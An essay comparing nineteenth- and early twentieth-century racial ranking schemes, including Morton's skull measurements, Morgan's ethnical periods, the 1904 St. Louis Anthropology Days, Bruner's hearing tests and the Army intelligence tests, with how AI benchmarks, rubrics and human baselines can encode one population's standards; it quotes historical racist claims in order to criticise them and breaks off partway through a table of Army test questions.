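# The nineteenth-century scale of civilisation and the risk of similar rankings in AI evaluation

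## The scale of civilisation and how AI systems are scored

The scale of civilisation was a nineteenth-century ranking of peoples from "savage" to "civilised". Its makers put Western Europeans at the top and often put great apes below the lowest-ranked peoples. It had no official version. Anatomists ranked peoples by their heads, early anthropologists by their tools and customs, and popular writers by a mix of the two. Showmen used the ranking to arrange exhibitions of living people, and some psychologists later brought its assumptions into intelligence tests. Much of this work was scientific racism, the use of scientific methods or authority to claim that human races differ in inborn worth or ability.

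AI researchers build scales too. Companies publish a new model's scores on a set of tests, and readers rank models by those scores. The people who design the tests decide what to reward, and their choices may favour the language, knowledge or manners of one population. One hypothesis is that this favouring amounts to a new scale of civilisation. Testing it fairly requires comparing the old scale with the new tests on who received a score, who set the top of the scale, whether a low place was considered inborn, and how people used the results.

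### Ranking bodies

Petrus Camper (1722–1789), a Dutch anatomist who also drew and sculpted, wanted to express the beauty of a face in numbers. On a skull in profile, he drew one line from the forehead to the upper lip and another through the base of the nose and the ear opening. Later anatomists called the angle between them the facial angle. A jutting jaw and a sloping forehead make it small, while an upright face makes it large. The biographical page *Petrus Camper (1722-1789)* lists his figures: 42° for a tailed monkey, 58° for an orangutan, 70° for both an Angolan and a Kalmyk from Central Asia, 80° for a European, and 100° for the Apollo Belvedere, a famous classical statue. *Esthetics, Diagrammatics, and Metrics* (Sommer 2024) explains that Camper assigned anything above 80° to art and thought anything below 70° ape-like. The top of his scale was therefore a sculptor's ideal that Europeans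 came closest to but no population reached.

Camper based his series of heads on very little evidence. He owned only eight skulls from Africa and Asia. The skull of one Angolan child, whom he had dissected in public in Amsterdam in 1758, represented all of sub-Saharan Africa, and one Kalmyk skull represented both Asia and the Americas. He also chose which animal to place next to the human heads. According to the Leiden Special Collections Blog's *Petrus Camper’s facial angle theory and the missing monkey*, his 1768 sketch had a squirrel monkey there, at 50°. He later pinned a drawing of an orangutan over it, which reduced the difference in facial angle between the Angolan and the nearest animal from 20 degrees to 12.

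Camper believed that everyone descended from Adam and Eve, and he drew African profiles turning step by step into European ones to show that they were variations on one form, not that Africans were a lower kind of being. In *Race and Aesthetics in the Anthropology of Petrus Camper (1722-1789)*, Meijer argues that he took this kinship as a reason to treat Africans as equals. Readers after his death noticed instead that the African head stood beside the orangutan's. Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, the German physician who sorted humankind into five varieties, objected on technical grounds that skulls from quite different nations could share a facial angle, while skulls that looked alike could differ in it. Natural history textbooks included the angle despite his objection.

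Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, compared races by skull volume. He collected nearly a thousand skulls, partly to find out whether the races were one species or several separate creations. He filled each braincase with white pepper seed, measured how much it held, and published averages by race in *Crania Americana* (1839). He became dissatisfied with the seed, switched to lead shot, and published new averages in 1849. *The Mismeasure of Science* (Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues, 2011) reprints the averages, and *The fault in his seeds* (Mitchell, 2018) gives the number of skulls behind the 1839 figures.

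| Morton's label | Skulls in 1839 | Average in 1839, seed (cubic inches) | Average in 1849, shot (cubic inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 52 | 87 | 92 |
| Mongolian | 10 | 83 | between 79 and 83 |
| Malay | 18 | 81 | 85 |
| American (Native American) | 147 | 80 | 79 |
| Ethiopian (African) | 29 | 78 | 83 |

Caucasians came first both times, but Africans rose from last place to third, and Native Americans dropped to the bottom. The 1839 figure for "Mongolians" was based on ten skulls.

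In 1978 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Morton of unconscious bias, and he repeated the charge in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Seed is light and compresses, so a measurer can pack it loosely or tightly without noticing, which is much harder to do with shot. Gould worked out which skulls Morton had probably used in 1839 and compared their averages for seed and shot. The change to shot raised the African average by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American by 2.2 and the Caucasian by 1.8. Gould suspected that Morton had under-filled African skulls when he used seed.

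Lewis and colleagues remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls for which Morton had published a capacity. Only seven of his shot figures were clearly wrong, and the errors did not favour Caucasians. Of the three skulls that Morton overestimated most, two were ones he had classed as Black. The team also found mistakes in Gould's work, including the omission of 34 skulls from his recalculated Native American average. Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, replied that these findings did not answer Gould's charge, because he had accepted the shot figures as accurate. His evidence was the gap between the seed and shot measurements, which nobody can test by measuring the skulls again.

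Mitchell found a better test in an archived copy of Morton's 1840 catalogue, Morton's own, in which he had handwritten seed measurements for at least 51 skulls. Among skulls measured with both seed and shot, the shot measurements were higher by an average of 3.4 cubic inches for Caucasian skulls and 1.9 for African skulls, the reverse of the pattern Gould had inferred. Gould's gap probably arose because Morton borrowed many of the skulls he measured in 1839 and never measured them again, so the two averages came from different collections. The African comparison rests on five skulls, and most of the seed data are still missing. Gould's charge is now weak, though Mitchell does not call it refuted.

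Accurate figures did not make Morton's ranking sound. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had already filled 248 skulls with millet seed, weighed the seed, and published the results in 1836. Mitchell averaged Tiedemann's figures by race and got Caucasians first, at 39.6 ounces, and Africans last, at 37.2, much as in Morton's table. Tiedemann himself had compared ranges, not averages. African skulls ran from about 25 to 54 ounces and Caucasian skulls from about 28 to 57, so the two ranges overlapped almost completely. He concluded that anatomy gave no ground for placing Africans below Europeans, and he ended his tables with an attack on the slave trade. Morton compared averages, and he ended an 1844 book by remarking that Africans had been servants and slaves in ancient times as well. Neither man explained his choice of statistic.

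Scholars still disagree about what Morton thought the volumes meant. Lewis and colleagues doubt that he equated skull capacity with intelligence, while Mitchell notes that Morton's opinions of each race's mental powers closely followed the order of his averages. Kaplan et al. (2015) raise a more basic objection that applies on either reading: evidence of this kind could not answer a question about race and intelligence. Skull volume varies with climate, and with stature and sex, which Morton ignored. Test designers call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it supports the conclusion drawn from it. Morton's shot measurements were reliable but not valid as a measure of intellect, and measuring more carefully would not have made them valid.

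Josiah Nott, an Alabama doctor, admired Samuel Morton's work. According to the website Theories of Race, he cited Morton's skull measurements as evidence of intellectual capacity in lectures in Mobile in 1844, and stressed supposed likenesses between Africans and apes. Ten years later, Nott and the Egyptologist George Gliddon dedicated *Types of Mankind* (1854) to Morton's memory. One plate in the book shows the heads of the Apollo Belvedere, a Black man and a chimpanzee, one above another, each beside a skull. The Society Pages' *Whites, Blacks, Apes in the Great Chain of Being* (2012) reproduces the plate but wrongly credits it to a book by the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel. Camper had given the Apollo a facial angle of 100°, beyond that of any living person, but the plate presents the statue as a human type, with a skull labelled "Greek". Gould pointed out in *The Mismeasure of Man* that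 the draughtsman had also enlarged the chimpanzee's skull and lengthened the Black man's jaw.

By this stage measurements added almost nothing to the argument. Nott wrote of another row of skulls in the same book that such types "speak for themselves", and that an anatomist needed no more study to tell them apart than a schoolboy needs to tell turkeys from peacocks. Sommer (2024) quotes the passage in *Prichard's Third Edition of Researches (1836–47)* and reports that Nott held the great races to be separate creations, used this claim against the opponents of slavery, and boasted that Morton's books had helped the American Secretary of State to defend slavery in negotiations with Britain over Texas. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's government encyclopedia, readers there used the book to support the view that Māori had a separate origin.

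### Ranking societies

In "The Science of Culture", the opening chapter of *Primitive Culture* (1871), the English anthropologist Edward Tylor defined culture or civilisation as everything that people acquire as members of a society, from knowledge and belief to law and custom. On this definition, customs are learned rather than biologically inherited. Tylor nonetheless thought that all societies developed along a single path, and BRANCH, an online reference work on nineteenth-century Britain, notes that he never wrote of "cultures" in the plural. Later in the book he ranked five societies in an ascending order that he thought few would dispute: Australian, Tahitian, Aztec, Chinese, Italian. He judged them by such things as metalworking, farming, building, scientific knowledge and political organisation. He acknowledged that educated Europeans and Americans set this standard by placing their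 own nations at one end of the series and "savage tribes" at the other.

Lewis Henry Morgan, a lawyer from New York State who had studied the Iroquois, tried to replace this loose order with fixed requirements. His *Ancient Society* (1877) divided human history into seven "ethnical periods" and named the invention or skill that opened each one. The result was what teachers would call a rubric, a written list of criteria or levels for marking an answer.

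| Period | What admitted a people | Morgan's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Savagery | Nothing; the starting point of humankind | None that survived into recorded history |
| Middle Savagery | Fishing and the use of fire | Australians, most Polynesians |
| Upper Savagery | The bow and arrow | Athapascan peoples near Hudson's Bay, peoples of the Columbia valley |
| Lower Barbarism | Pottery | Iroquois, Cherokee, Choctaw |
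| Middle Barbarism | Domestic animals in the Eastern hemisphere; irrigated crops and building in adobe or stone in the Western | Aztecs, Zuni, ancient Britons |
| Upper Barbarism | Smelting iron | Greeks of Homer's age, Germanic tribes of Caesar's time |
| Civilisation | A phonetic alphabet and written records | Greece and Rome once literate, and their modern heirs |

Morgan's ranking of the Polynesians shows how such a rubric goes wrong. He put most of them in Middle Savagery, one step above the bottom, because they generally lacked the bow and, on most islands, pottery. He valued the bow because it was the first deadly hunting weapon and gave people a steady supply of game. That reasoning suits a forest or a plain but has little force on small islands with almost no large land animals to shoot. Polynesians had settled islands thousands of miles apart in ocean-going canoes, but the rubric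 gave no credit for navigation. They also farmed taro and yams, lived under hereditary chiefs, and kept pigs. Domestic animals were the entry requirement for Middle Barbarism, three levels higher. The pigs did not raise the Polynesians' rank because a people had to meet each level's requirement in turn, and one without the bow could not move up.

Pottery was a further problem for Morgan's scale. He classed as savages only peoples who had never had pottery, and he recorded that the Tongans and Fijians, unlike most of their neighbours, had it. Pottery alone therefore put them a whole stage above those neighbours. Archaeologists have since found that the ancestors of the Polynesians made pots, now known as Lapita ware, and that their descendants later stopped, so by Morgan's own rule the Polynesians were not savages. His scale also had no place for a people that gave up a technique because it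 no longer needed it.

Morgan knew that one list would not fit every continent, so he accepted irrigated maize and adobe houses in place of domestic animals in the Americas, and hieroglyphs on stone in place of an alphabet. He allowed Polynesia no such substitute for the bow. He also overruled his own criteria when he disliked the result. The ancient Britons had iron, which should have put them in Upper Barbarism, but he placed them a level lower because he thought their domestic institutions lagged behind the tools they had acquired from more advanced neighbours. He acknowledged that the boundary at pottery was "necessarily arbitrary" and that there would be exceptions. He intended the scale as a provisional classification for studying history, but he still presented living Australians and Polynesians to readers in 1877 as examples of their own remote ancestors.

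### Whether rank was inborn

Many of the skull measurers claimed that heredity, not circumstance, fixes a group's place. Morton argued that racial differences, including those in skull size, could not change over time, and Nott declared that no known cause could turn one type of man into another. Camper, Blumenbach and Tiedemann also measured heads but did not believe this.

Tylor and Morgan attributed a people's rank to its history. UC Santa Barbara's *Human Progress and Cultural Evolution* says Tylor held that all people share the same basic capabilities, and that cultures had developed more or less according to their past. Morgan wrote that the brain was the same in all races and that this was one reason distant peoples had made similar inventions. He was not wholly consistent, since he also thought long ages of experience had been necessary to "prepare the human brain" for the idea of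 property. But he thought a people low on his scale could rise, as the Greeks and the Germans had. His account therefore gave no grounds for defending slavery as permanent, as Nott's did, but it still placed Europe at the top and everyone else behind.

Anténor Firmin, a Haitian lawyer and diplomat, attacked the claim of inborn difference as a member of the Society of Anthropology of Paris, which was promoting it. The society elected him in 1884, when its members treated Black inferiority as a settled fact. He rose to speak only twice, and other members silenced him both times. In 1885 he published *De l'égalité des races humaines* (*The Equality of the Human Races*), a reply to Arthur de Gobineau, who had ranked the white race first, and to the Paris craniologist Paul Broca. Firmin compared the measurers' tables and argued that they contradicted one another too often to support any ranking.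 He also sided with Tiedemann and, in a line that Mitchell quotes, predicted "increasingly convincing proof that Tiedemann was right".

Franz Boas, a German-born anthropologist working in the United States, challenged the idea that all societies develop along a single path. In "The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology" (1896), he argued that the same custom can arise in different places from different causes. Some peoples wore masks to deceive spirits, others to honour a dead person. Clans had formed in one place when a tribe split and in another when separate groups joined. If so, finding the same trait in two societies does not show that they are at the same stage, and a scholar has to prove that two cases are comparable before comparing them. This was a more fundamental objection to Morgan than a correction about pottery. Firmin's argument still allowed for a ladder on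 which every race had an equal chance, while Boas's left no reason to think that societies were on one ladder.

### Scoring AI systems

Boas's demand also applies to a table of test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, is a simple example. It asks a model multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the score is the share the model gets right. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by such scores. Some leaderboards use votes instead of an answer key. Visitors to a website see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking.

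Open-ended work, such as an essay or medical advice, usually needs a rubric. For a reply to someone with chest pain, a rubric might give five points for advice to call an ambulance and two for asking when the pain began, and take away three for a confident diagnosis. People take a long time to mark thousands of answers, so developers often use another AI model, called a model-based grader, to score them against the rubric. The grader is cheap and quick, but its scores reflect the preferences it picked up in its own training.

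A score of 70 per cent on a benchmark means little without a human baseline, which is the score that a sample of people gets on the same benchmark. The baseline depends on who is in the sample. Specialists and passers-by will score very differently on the same medical questions, and so will native speakers and learners on a Swahili test.

In these arrangements a population, meaning any group of people who share a language, culture, profession or nationality, can play four roles. It can receive the score. It can set the standard, as when its members write the rubric or its habits define a good answer. It can supply material for the questions, such as texts, facts or recordings. Or it can judge, by marking answers or voting.

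In his plate, Camper, a Dutch professor, used the skull of an Angolan boy to score all of sub-Saharan Africa against a standard taken from ancient sculpture. Morgan similarly scored Aboriginal Australians using facts that an English missionary, Lorimer Fison, had sent him by letter, and the Australians had no say in the criteria or the verdict. On the old scale, Europeans nearly always set the standard and judged, while the peoples at the bottom supplied the material and received the score.

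Most AI tests score a model, which is a strong reason to doubt the comparison with the scale of civilisation. If a model does badly on questions in Yoruba, the low mark belongs to the model and does not place Yoruba speakers lower on any scale. They may benefit, because the developer now has a fault to fix, whereas Morton's table offered no such benefit to the people it ranked.

People still largely fill the other three roles, and an old pattern could return there without anyone intending it. Rubric writers from one country may describe a good answer as the kind people give at home. A model that meets that description will rank higher, developers will train the next model to meet it, and users elsewhere will get a system that treats their own way of arguing or being polite as inferior. People can also be scored again themselves. A human baseline scores human beings, whatever its purpose.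 A grader built to rank models can also be used later to mark school essays or job applications, and it then ranks the people who wrote them by the same preferences.

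## Human exhibitions and the tests at St. Louis in 1904

Far more people learned of the scale of civilisation at a show than from the books of Tylor or Morgan. Human exhibitions, which displayed living people to the public as specimens of their race or culture, were common in Europe and North America from the 1870s to the 1930s. French historians popularised the term "human zoo" for them in the early 2000s. Some scholars dislike the term because it obscures the fact that many performers signed contracts and bargained over their pay.

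### Living people on show

Carl Hagenbeck (1844–1913) sold wild animals in Hamburg. In 1874, when trade was slow, a painter friend suggested that he show reindeer with their herders, and Hagenbeck brought over a group of Sámi with their tents and sledges. The show made money, and two years later his agent returned from Sudan with animals and a party of Nubians, who drew crowds in Paris, London and Berlin. The Jardin d'Acclimatation, a zoological garden in Paris, copied the idea in 1877 and doubled its attendance. It had put on about thirty such shows by 1912.

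Hagenbeck rebuilt a piece of the performers' homeland, with dwellings, tools and animals, and had whole families cook, carve, dance and hunt in front of the public. Organisers altered these scenes when they thought it would sell more tickets. Some dressed women in skimpy costumes that reflected European fantasies more than what the women wore at home. Governments adopted such exhibitions to advertise their colonies. The Paris World's Fair of 1889, which drew 28 million visitors, had a "Negro Village" of about 400 people. In 1931 about a hundred Kanak people from New Caledonia had to play cannibals at the Jardin d'Acclimatation while the French government held its Colonial Exposition across the city.

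Anthropologists regularly visited the shows to study living people, whereas anatomists such as Morton had worked from skulls. Rudolf Virchow, the pathologist who dominated the Berlin Society for Anthropology, measured Hagenbeck's performers and described them at the society's meetings. The Society of Anthropology of Paris, whose members silenced Firmin, sent commissions with measuring instruments to the Jardin d'Acclimatation. Showmen could then advertise a professor's interest as proof that the performers were genuine. The anthropologists treated the few people in a troupe as samples of a race, even though the troupe consisted of whoever an agent had managed to hire.

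Consent and pay varied widely. Abraham Ulrikab, a literate Christian Inuk from Labrador, agreed to tour for Hagenbeck in 1880, partly to pay off debts, and kept a diary of the journey. Hagenbeck's agent neglected to have the group of eight vaccinated, though the law required it, and by January 1881 all of them had died of smallpox. Recruiters then made medical checks routine. Other people had no say in being exhibited, because the exhibitor had bought them. Performers could sometimes end a show. At a Congolese village exhibited in Brussels as late as 1958, the residents protested at how spectators treated them, demanded to go home, and closed the exhibit.

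### McGee's path of progress

The St. Louis fair of 1904, officially the Louisiana Purchase Exposition, covered nearly 1,200 acres and received about 20 million visitors. W. J. McGee, a self-taught geologist who had turned to the study of Native American peoples, ran its Department of Anthropology. He sorted humankind into four grades: savagery, barbarism, civilisation and enlightenment. He took the first three from Morgan and added the fourth for modern Americans and north-west Europeans.

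McGee wanted living examples of human extremes, so he sent for people from the Congo, supposedly the smallest in the world, and Tehuelche from Patagonia, supposedly among the largest. Other groups included Ainu from northern Japan, Cocopa from the Mexican borderlands, and two peoples from Vancouver Island. Their camps lay below the Model Indian School, which stood on a rise and where visitors could watch pupils from the government's boarding schools at their lessons. The walk uphill was meant to represent human progress. The American colonial administration ran a separate Philippine display with more than 1,100 Filipinos, which followed a similar order, from peoples the organisers called savage to uniformed police who drilled in public.

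The school at the top of the hill fitted McGee's belief that teaching could raise a people's grade. He also believed that brains grew and hands became more skilful from one grade to the next, so a low grade in his scheme had some bodily basis too. His view fell somewhere between those of Morgan, who ranked peoples by their inventions, and Morton, who ranked them by their skulls. He might have learned which man was nearer the truth from the contests and measurements he helped arrange that summer.

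### The Anthropology Days

St. Louis also hosted the Olympic Games that year as part of the fair. James Sullivan directed the Games and headed the fair's Department of Physical Culture. He and McGee had heard startling stories about the speed and strength of the people on show and decided to check whether they were true. On 12 and 13 August, about two weeks before the main Olympic athletics, they held a sports meeting for the exhibited peoples alone. Sullivan (1905) published the results in *Spalding's Official Athletic Almanac for 1905* as the first athletic records of "savages" competing only against one another.

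The entrants were Africans, Filipinos, Tehuelche, Ainu, Cocopa, Syrians from Beirut, and Native Americans of several nations, many of whom were attached to the Indian School. Each group held its own heats on the first day, and the top men from each group competed in finals on the second. Sullivan compared the results with those of white American athletes.

| Event | Best result | A low result | Sullivan's comparison |
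|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yards | 11.8 seconds, George Menz (Sioux) | 14.6 seconds, Lamba (Congo) | The sprinter Arthur Duffey could have given Lamba a 40-yard start |
| 16-pound shot | 33 ft 10½ in, W. Dietz (listed as Sioux) | 11 ft 1½ in, Ota Benga (Congo) | American record, 48 ft 7 in |
| 56-pound weight | 15 ft 11 in, George Menz | 3 ft 6 in, Kuto Roz (Ainu) | One throw by the champion John Flanagan beat three Tehuelche throws added together |
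| Pole climb, about 50 ft | 20.4 seconds, a Filipino climber | 58.6 seconds, Loumbungo (Congo) | American rope-climbing record, 15.8 seconds for 35 ft 8 in |

The entrants had very little preparation. Martin Delaney, an athletics coach from St. Louis University, demonstrated each field event, and then the contest began. Sullivan found it hard to explain to eight or ten men on a starting line that they should run when a pistol went off. At the finish, many runners stopped at the tape or ducked under it. Sullivan conceded that it might have been a mistake not to give the interpreters another day to explain what the officials wanted, and that many entrants may not have known they were supposed to do their best.

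Some of the events were meant to be familiar to the competitors but were less familiar than they looked. Sullivan thought of the javelin as an enlarged spear, but the men had to throw it from inside a seven-foot circle at a post one foot square, and only three of about two dozen hit it. In the archery, only two men pierced a target 42 yards away. S. C. Simms, an anthropologist from the Field Museum in Chicago who helped to run the meeting, suggested that these archers mostly shot at moving objects from horseback. That can have been true of only some of them, since people in the Congo forest do not hunt on horseback. But forest hunters also have little reason to practise 42-yard shots at a fixed board.

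The pole climb was the only event in which an entrant clearly beat the American record that Sullivan chose. The winner climbed at about 2.5 feet a second, against 2.3 for the record holder, who climbed a rope, and Sullivan doubted that any trained American could match him after years of practice. Sullivan credited the climb to an Igorot, from the highlands of Luzon, but his own table of results and a photograph caption identify the winner as a Negrito, from a different Philippine people. He let only Tehuelche compete in throwing bolos, the weighted thongs that Tehuelche herdsmen used to bring down animals, so there was no white result to compare with theirs.

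Sullivan concluded that the savage was "a very much overrated man from an athletic point of view", and he asked lecturers and authors to stop mentioning the natural athletic ability of such peoples unless they could prove it. After a game of shinny, a kind of hockey, between the Congo group and the Cocopa, he attributed the lack of teamwork to "the lack of the necessary brain". McGee replied that nobody had taught these men the events, and that with a professional trainer they might soon do as well as many Americans. Sullivan printed the reply and said he doubted it.

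Sullivan's own almanac supports McGee. Native Americans who had learned American sports won nearly all the running, jumping and throwing events, but Sullivan called them "Americanized" Indians and left them out of his verdict on the savage, so their success did not count as evidence against it. A few pages earlier he had printed the season's football scores, including a 47 to 0 win over Washington University of St. Louis by the Haskell Indians, a team from a government Indian school. He also wrote that the meeting had disproved tales of southern African stamina. Two weeks later, two African men, Taw and Mashiani, ran in the Olympic marathon, in which more than half the field dropped out. According to the reference article *Olympic Games of 1904*, they finished ninth and twelfth.

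McGee held a second contest in September, after giving the participants time to practise. Later historians report that they performed better and that the crowd was much larger. But no published records from it became as well known as Sullivan's, and the contest cannot show how much the practice helped.

### The laboratory in Cupples Hall

McGee's department also ran a testing laboratory in the basement of Cupples Hall, on the campus of Washington University. Robert Woodworth, a psychologist at Columbia University, directed it with help from his graduate student Frank Bruner. The Association for Psychological Science's *Meet Me at the Fair* reports that they tested about 1,100 people. They measured head size, stature, strength, breathing and reaction time, along with eyesight, colour vision, touch, taste and hearing. They also used form boards, in which a person fits blocks into holes of matching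 shapes. At the time, many psychologists believed that quick reactions and sharp senses were signs of intelligence. Later studies found that such measures were unrelated to how well people did at school.

The hearing tests became Bruner's doctoral thesis. Bruner (1908) reported on two of them in *The Hearing of Primitive Peoples*. The first used a whistle to find the highest pitch a person could hear. The second found the faintest sound each ear could detect, and the person had to count the sounds to show that they had heard them. The table gives his results for the faintest sound. A 2 in the third column means that the group needed a sound wave twice as strong as the white group did.

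| Group | People | Faintest sound, left ear (whites = 1) | Place, left ear | Place, right ear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whites | 156 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Congo group | 6 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Indian School pupils | 63 | 1.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cocopa | 10 | 1.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Vancouver Island | 7 | 1.4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ainu | 7 | 2.4 | 6 | 7 |
| Tehuelche | 4 | 2.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Filipinos | 137 | 3.8 | 8 | 8 |

Bruner declared that the one fact that stood out was the "clearly evident superiority of Whites over all other races" in both the keenness and the range of their hearing. The claim about range does not fit his own remarks on the Congo group, whose upper limits of hearing were so high that he would have had to rank them equal to or above whites if a larger sample had scored the same way.

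The groups in Bruner's hearing tests were hardly comparable. Most of the white subjects were visitors who volunteered while looking at the exhibits, and many were college graduates or teachers. Bruner tested about 200 of them and discarded those who were too young or too old for a fair comparison. Hearing declines with age, yet the seven people from Vancouver Island included a man of about 65, along with two of his daughters and a nephew, and one of the four Tehuelche was 55. The Filipinos all belonged to the Philippine Constabulary, an armed police force, and hearing damage from gunfire may account for part of their low scores.

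The group labels were also unreliable. Of the 64 Indian School pupils whose records Bruner used for the second test, 46 had some white ancestry. He treated "Cocopa" and "Seri" as two names for one people, though the Cocopa farmed the delta of the Colorado River and the Seri hunted and fished on the coast of Sonora. One of his six "Pigmies", Latuna, is almost certainly the "Prince Lotuna" whom Sullivan's tables list as Bakuba, a kingdom whose people are of ordinary height.

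Even in the better-founded comparison, between whites and the Indian School pupils, the two groups' scores largely overlapped. If the groups had heard equally well, about half of the pupils would have reached the white median; 38 per cent did with the left ear and 20 per cent with the right. Bruner put the odds that whites truly heard better at nearly 200 to 1 for the right ear but only 6 to 1 for the left. There may have been a real difference between the groups he tested, but knowing whether someone was white or Native American would have been a poor guide to how well that person heard.

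Woodworth made this kind of overlap central to his own account. In *Racial Differences in Mental Traits*, an address published in *Science* in 1910, he warned that a difference between two averages tempts people to imagine two separate types, even when most members of both groups fall within the same range. Tiedemann had made much the same point about skulls in 1836. Woodworth reported that whites, Native Americans, Inuit, Ainu, Filipinos and Sinhalese differed little on the form board, while the Igorot, the Negrito and the Congo group did much worse, with little overlap. But he pointed out that the task may have been less familiar to hunting peoples than to settled ones, and he called the result a "crumb" that was about all testing could so far offer on race and intelligence.

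The two men had run the same laboratory but disagreed about how to interpret its data. Bruner used averages to rank races, while Woodworth questioned how much could be concluded from them. Woodworth later edited the series in which Klineberg (1928) published *An Experimental Study of Speed and Other Factors in "Racial" Differences*. Klineberg found that white children worked faster than Yakama children on tasks like the form board, but that the Yakama children made fewer errors. A test scored on speed would therefore have ranked the groups by how much each cared about working quickly.

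### Faults in the tests

People who test AI systems know that a model can score low because it cannot do the task or because it did not understand what the test required. To tell these apart, they may show the model worked examples, allow several attempts, and check whether a wrong answer is merely in the wrong format. The entrants at St. Louis had only Delaney's demonstration. A runner who stopped at the tape made something like a formatting error, but the result was recorded as a lack of speed.

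In his account of the Olympic programme, Sullivan explained that schoolboys and college men had competed in separate classes because it would be "manifestly unfair" to set an elementary schoolboy against an older pupil. He made no such allowance for the people from the exhibits. He compared their times and distances with the records of Duffey and Flanagan, the best specialists in the country, and those who threw the 56-pound weight included an Ainu man of 57. A fair human baseline would have been American men of the same ages who had never tried the event. Sullivan remarked that a healthy ordinary man would beat the Tehuelche time of 13.6 seconds for 100 yards, but he never timed any ordinary men.

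Bruner's standard was just as one-sided, though he saw nothing odd in it. He had planned a third test, in which people would tell apart two tuning forks of slightly different pitch. Adjusting one fork also changed the character of its tone, and even his most intelligent white subjects listened for that instead. He reasonably decided that the test was faulty and dropped it. But when the Cocopa or the Congo group struggled with a test that white subjects could do, he attributed this to dullness and kept the test. He treated failure as evidence of a faulty test only when white subjects failed. Bruner did admit that counting the sounds took more than good hearing, and that he could not tell how far this explained the Filipinos' low scores, but he did not soften his conclusion.

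Both men set out to test a popular belief that "savages" had superior bodies or senses, and both reported that the evidence went against it, so the charge that they had fixed their conclusions in advance is partly unfair. But no result could have changed the ranking. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had argued that uncivilised people's sharp senses left them less energy for thought, so good scores would have been taken to confirm their low place, just as poor scores now were. Bruner referred to "the inferior races" on the first page of his thesis, before he had presented any measurements.

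Bruner's later work shows the habit more plainly. In *The Primitive Races in America*, he reviewed recent writing on Native and Black Americans. He noted that Howard Odum, a white sociologist, had based his account of Black people's minds only on observations and general questions, and Bruner called for controlled studies. He then repeated Odum's hostile generalisations at length. Odum had complained that Black people would not give him straight answers. In the South of that time they had good reason to be careful with a white questioner, but Bruner took their reticence as a clue to "the nature of the Negro's mental machinery". He was far more sceptical of Charles Eastman, a Dakota physician who had written about his own people's religion, and wondered whether Eastman's Indian was "more mythical than real".

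The scoring did not benefit the people scored, though McGee's September contest, which gave them time to practise, came closest. The results served readers who wanted to know how the exhibited peoples ranked. Two years later, the Bronx Zoo exhibited Ota Benga, who had competed in August, in its monkey house.

### Ota Benga

Ota Benga, who came last among the eight Africans in the shot put, was born around 1883 and lived in the forests near the Kasai River, in the Congo Free State. The state's army, which King Leopold II of Belgium used to force people to gather rubber, killed his wife and two children while he was away hunting. Slave traders later captured him. In 1904 Samuel Phillips Verner, a former missionary under contract to find "pygmies" for the St. Louis fair, bought Benga for a pound of salt and a bolt of cloth. Four Batwa men agreed to go with them after Benga told them Verner had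 saved his life.

Newspapers called Benga the only genuine African cannibal in America, citing his teeth, which had been filed to points when he was a boy. He charged visitors five cents to see them. The Africans also learned to charge for photographs and dances, but they had little control beyond charging fees. When they tried to spend quiet Sundays together in the woods, crowds followed them, and on 28 July soldiers had to hold back the spectators at one of their performances. Bruner complained that the Congo group took his tests too lightly and that the Tehuelche would not let him measure them until he paid what he called a bribe.

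Benga went home with Verner after the fair, married again, lost his second wife to a snakebite, and chose to return with Verner to the United States. In 1906 Verner, who was short of money, left him at the Bronx Zoo in New York. William Hornaday, the director, at first had him help with the animals. When Hornaday noticed that visitors paid more attention to Benga than to the animals, he encouraged Benga to hang his hammock in the Monkey House and shoot arrows at a target. On 8 September visitors found him on show in a cage with an orangutan called Dohong, a pairing of African and ape that Camper had earlier made on paper. A sign gave his height, weight and place of origin and announced that he would be on view every afternoon that month.

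Black ministers protested at once. James Gordon, who ran an orphanage for Black children in Brooklyn, told the zoo's officials that his race was "depressed enough, without exhibiting one of us with the apes". He also objected that the display promoted Darwin's theory, which he thought contrary to Christianity. Hornaday defended it as a valuable exhibit, with the support of Madison Grant, the secretary of the zoological society and later a leading eugenicist. The *New York Times* wrote in an editorial that it found the fuss hard to understand. It placed pygmies "very low in the human scale" and dismissed as out of date the idea that people differ mainly in their chances of an education. McGee had also ranked peoples, but he put a school at the top of the hill in his St. Louis exhibit, whereas the newspaper thought that Benga would gain nothing from one.

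The zoo took Benga off display and, after more trouble with the crowds that followed him around the grounds, released him into Gordon's care before the end of the year. In 1910 he moved to Lynchburg, Virginia, where the poet Anne Spencer tutored him in English and he attended school until he felt he knew enough of the language. He then found work in a tobacco factory and began saving to go home. War stopped the passenger ships in 1914, and he became depressed. He killed himself in March 1916. The society that runs the zoo apologised in 2020.

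## The US Army intelligence tests and the comparison with AI benchmarks

When the United States entered the First World War, thirteen years after the St. Louis fair, Robert Yerkes, a Harvard psychologist who had mostly studied animals, persuaded the army's medical department that mental tests would help it place recruits. By early 1919 his examiners had tested about 1.75 million men. The results gave people who believed in inborn racial rank far more data than Morton or Bruner had. Critics of AI evaluation now treat the tests as a warning about benchmarks.

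### What the recruits had to answer

Yerkes's team wrote two group tests. Army Alpha was for men who could read English, and its eight timed parts included arithmetic, word meanings, number series and general knowledge. Army Beta was for everyone else, who traced mazes, copied symbols and drew in the missing part of a picture while an assistant at the front of the room mimed the instructions. The examiners added up the points and gave each man a letter grade.

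Gould reprinted some of the questions in *The Mismeasure of Man*.

| Test | Question | Answer that scored |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Is Crisco a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product? | Food product (a cooking fat, on sale since 1911) |
| Alpha | Is Christy Mathewson famous as a writer, an artist, a baseball player or a comedian? | Baseball player |
| Alpha | Washington is to Adams as first is to what? | Second (the order of the presidents) |
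| Beta | What is missing from this tennis court? | The net |
| Beta | What is missing from this phonograph? | The horn |

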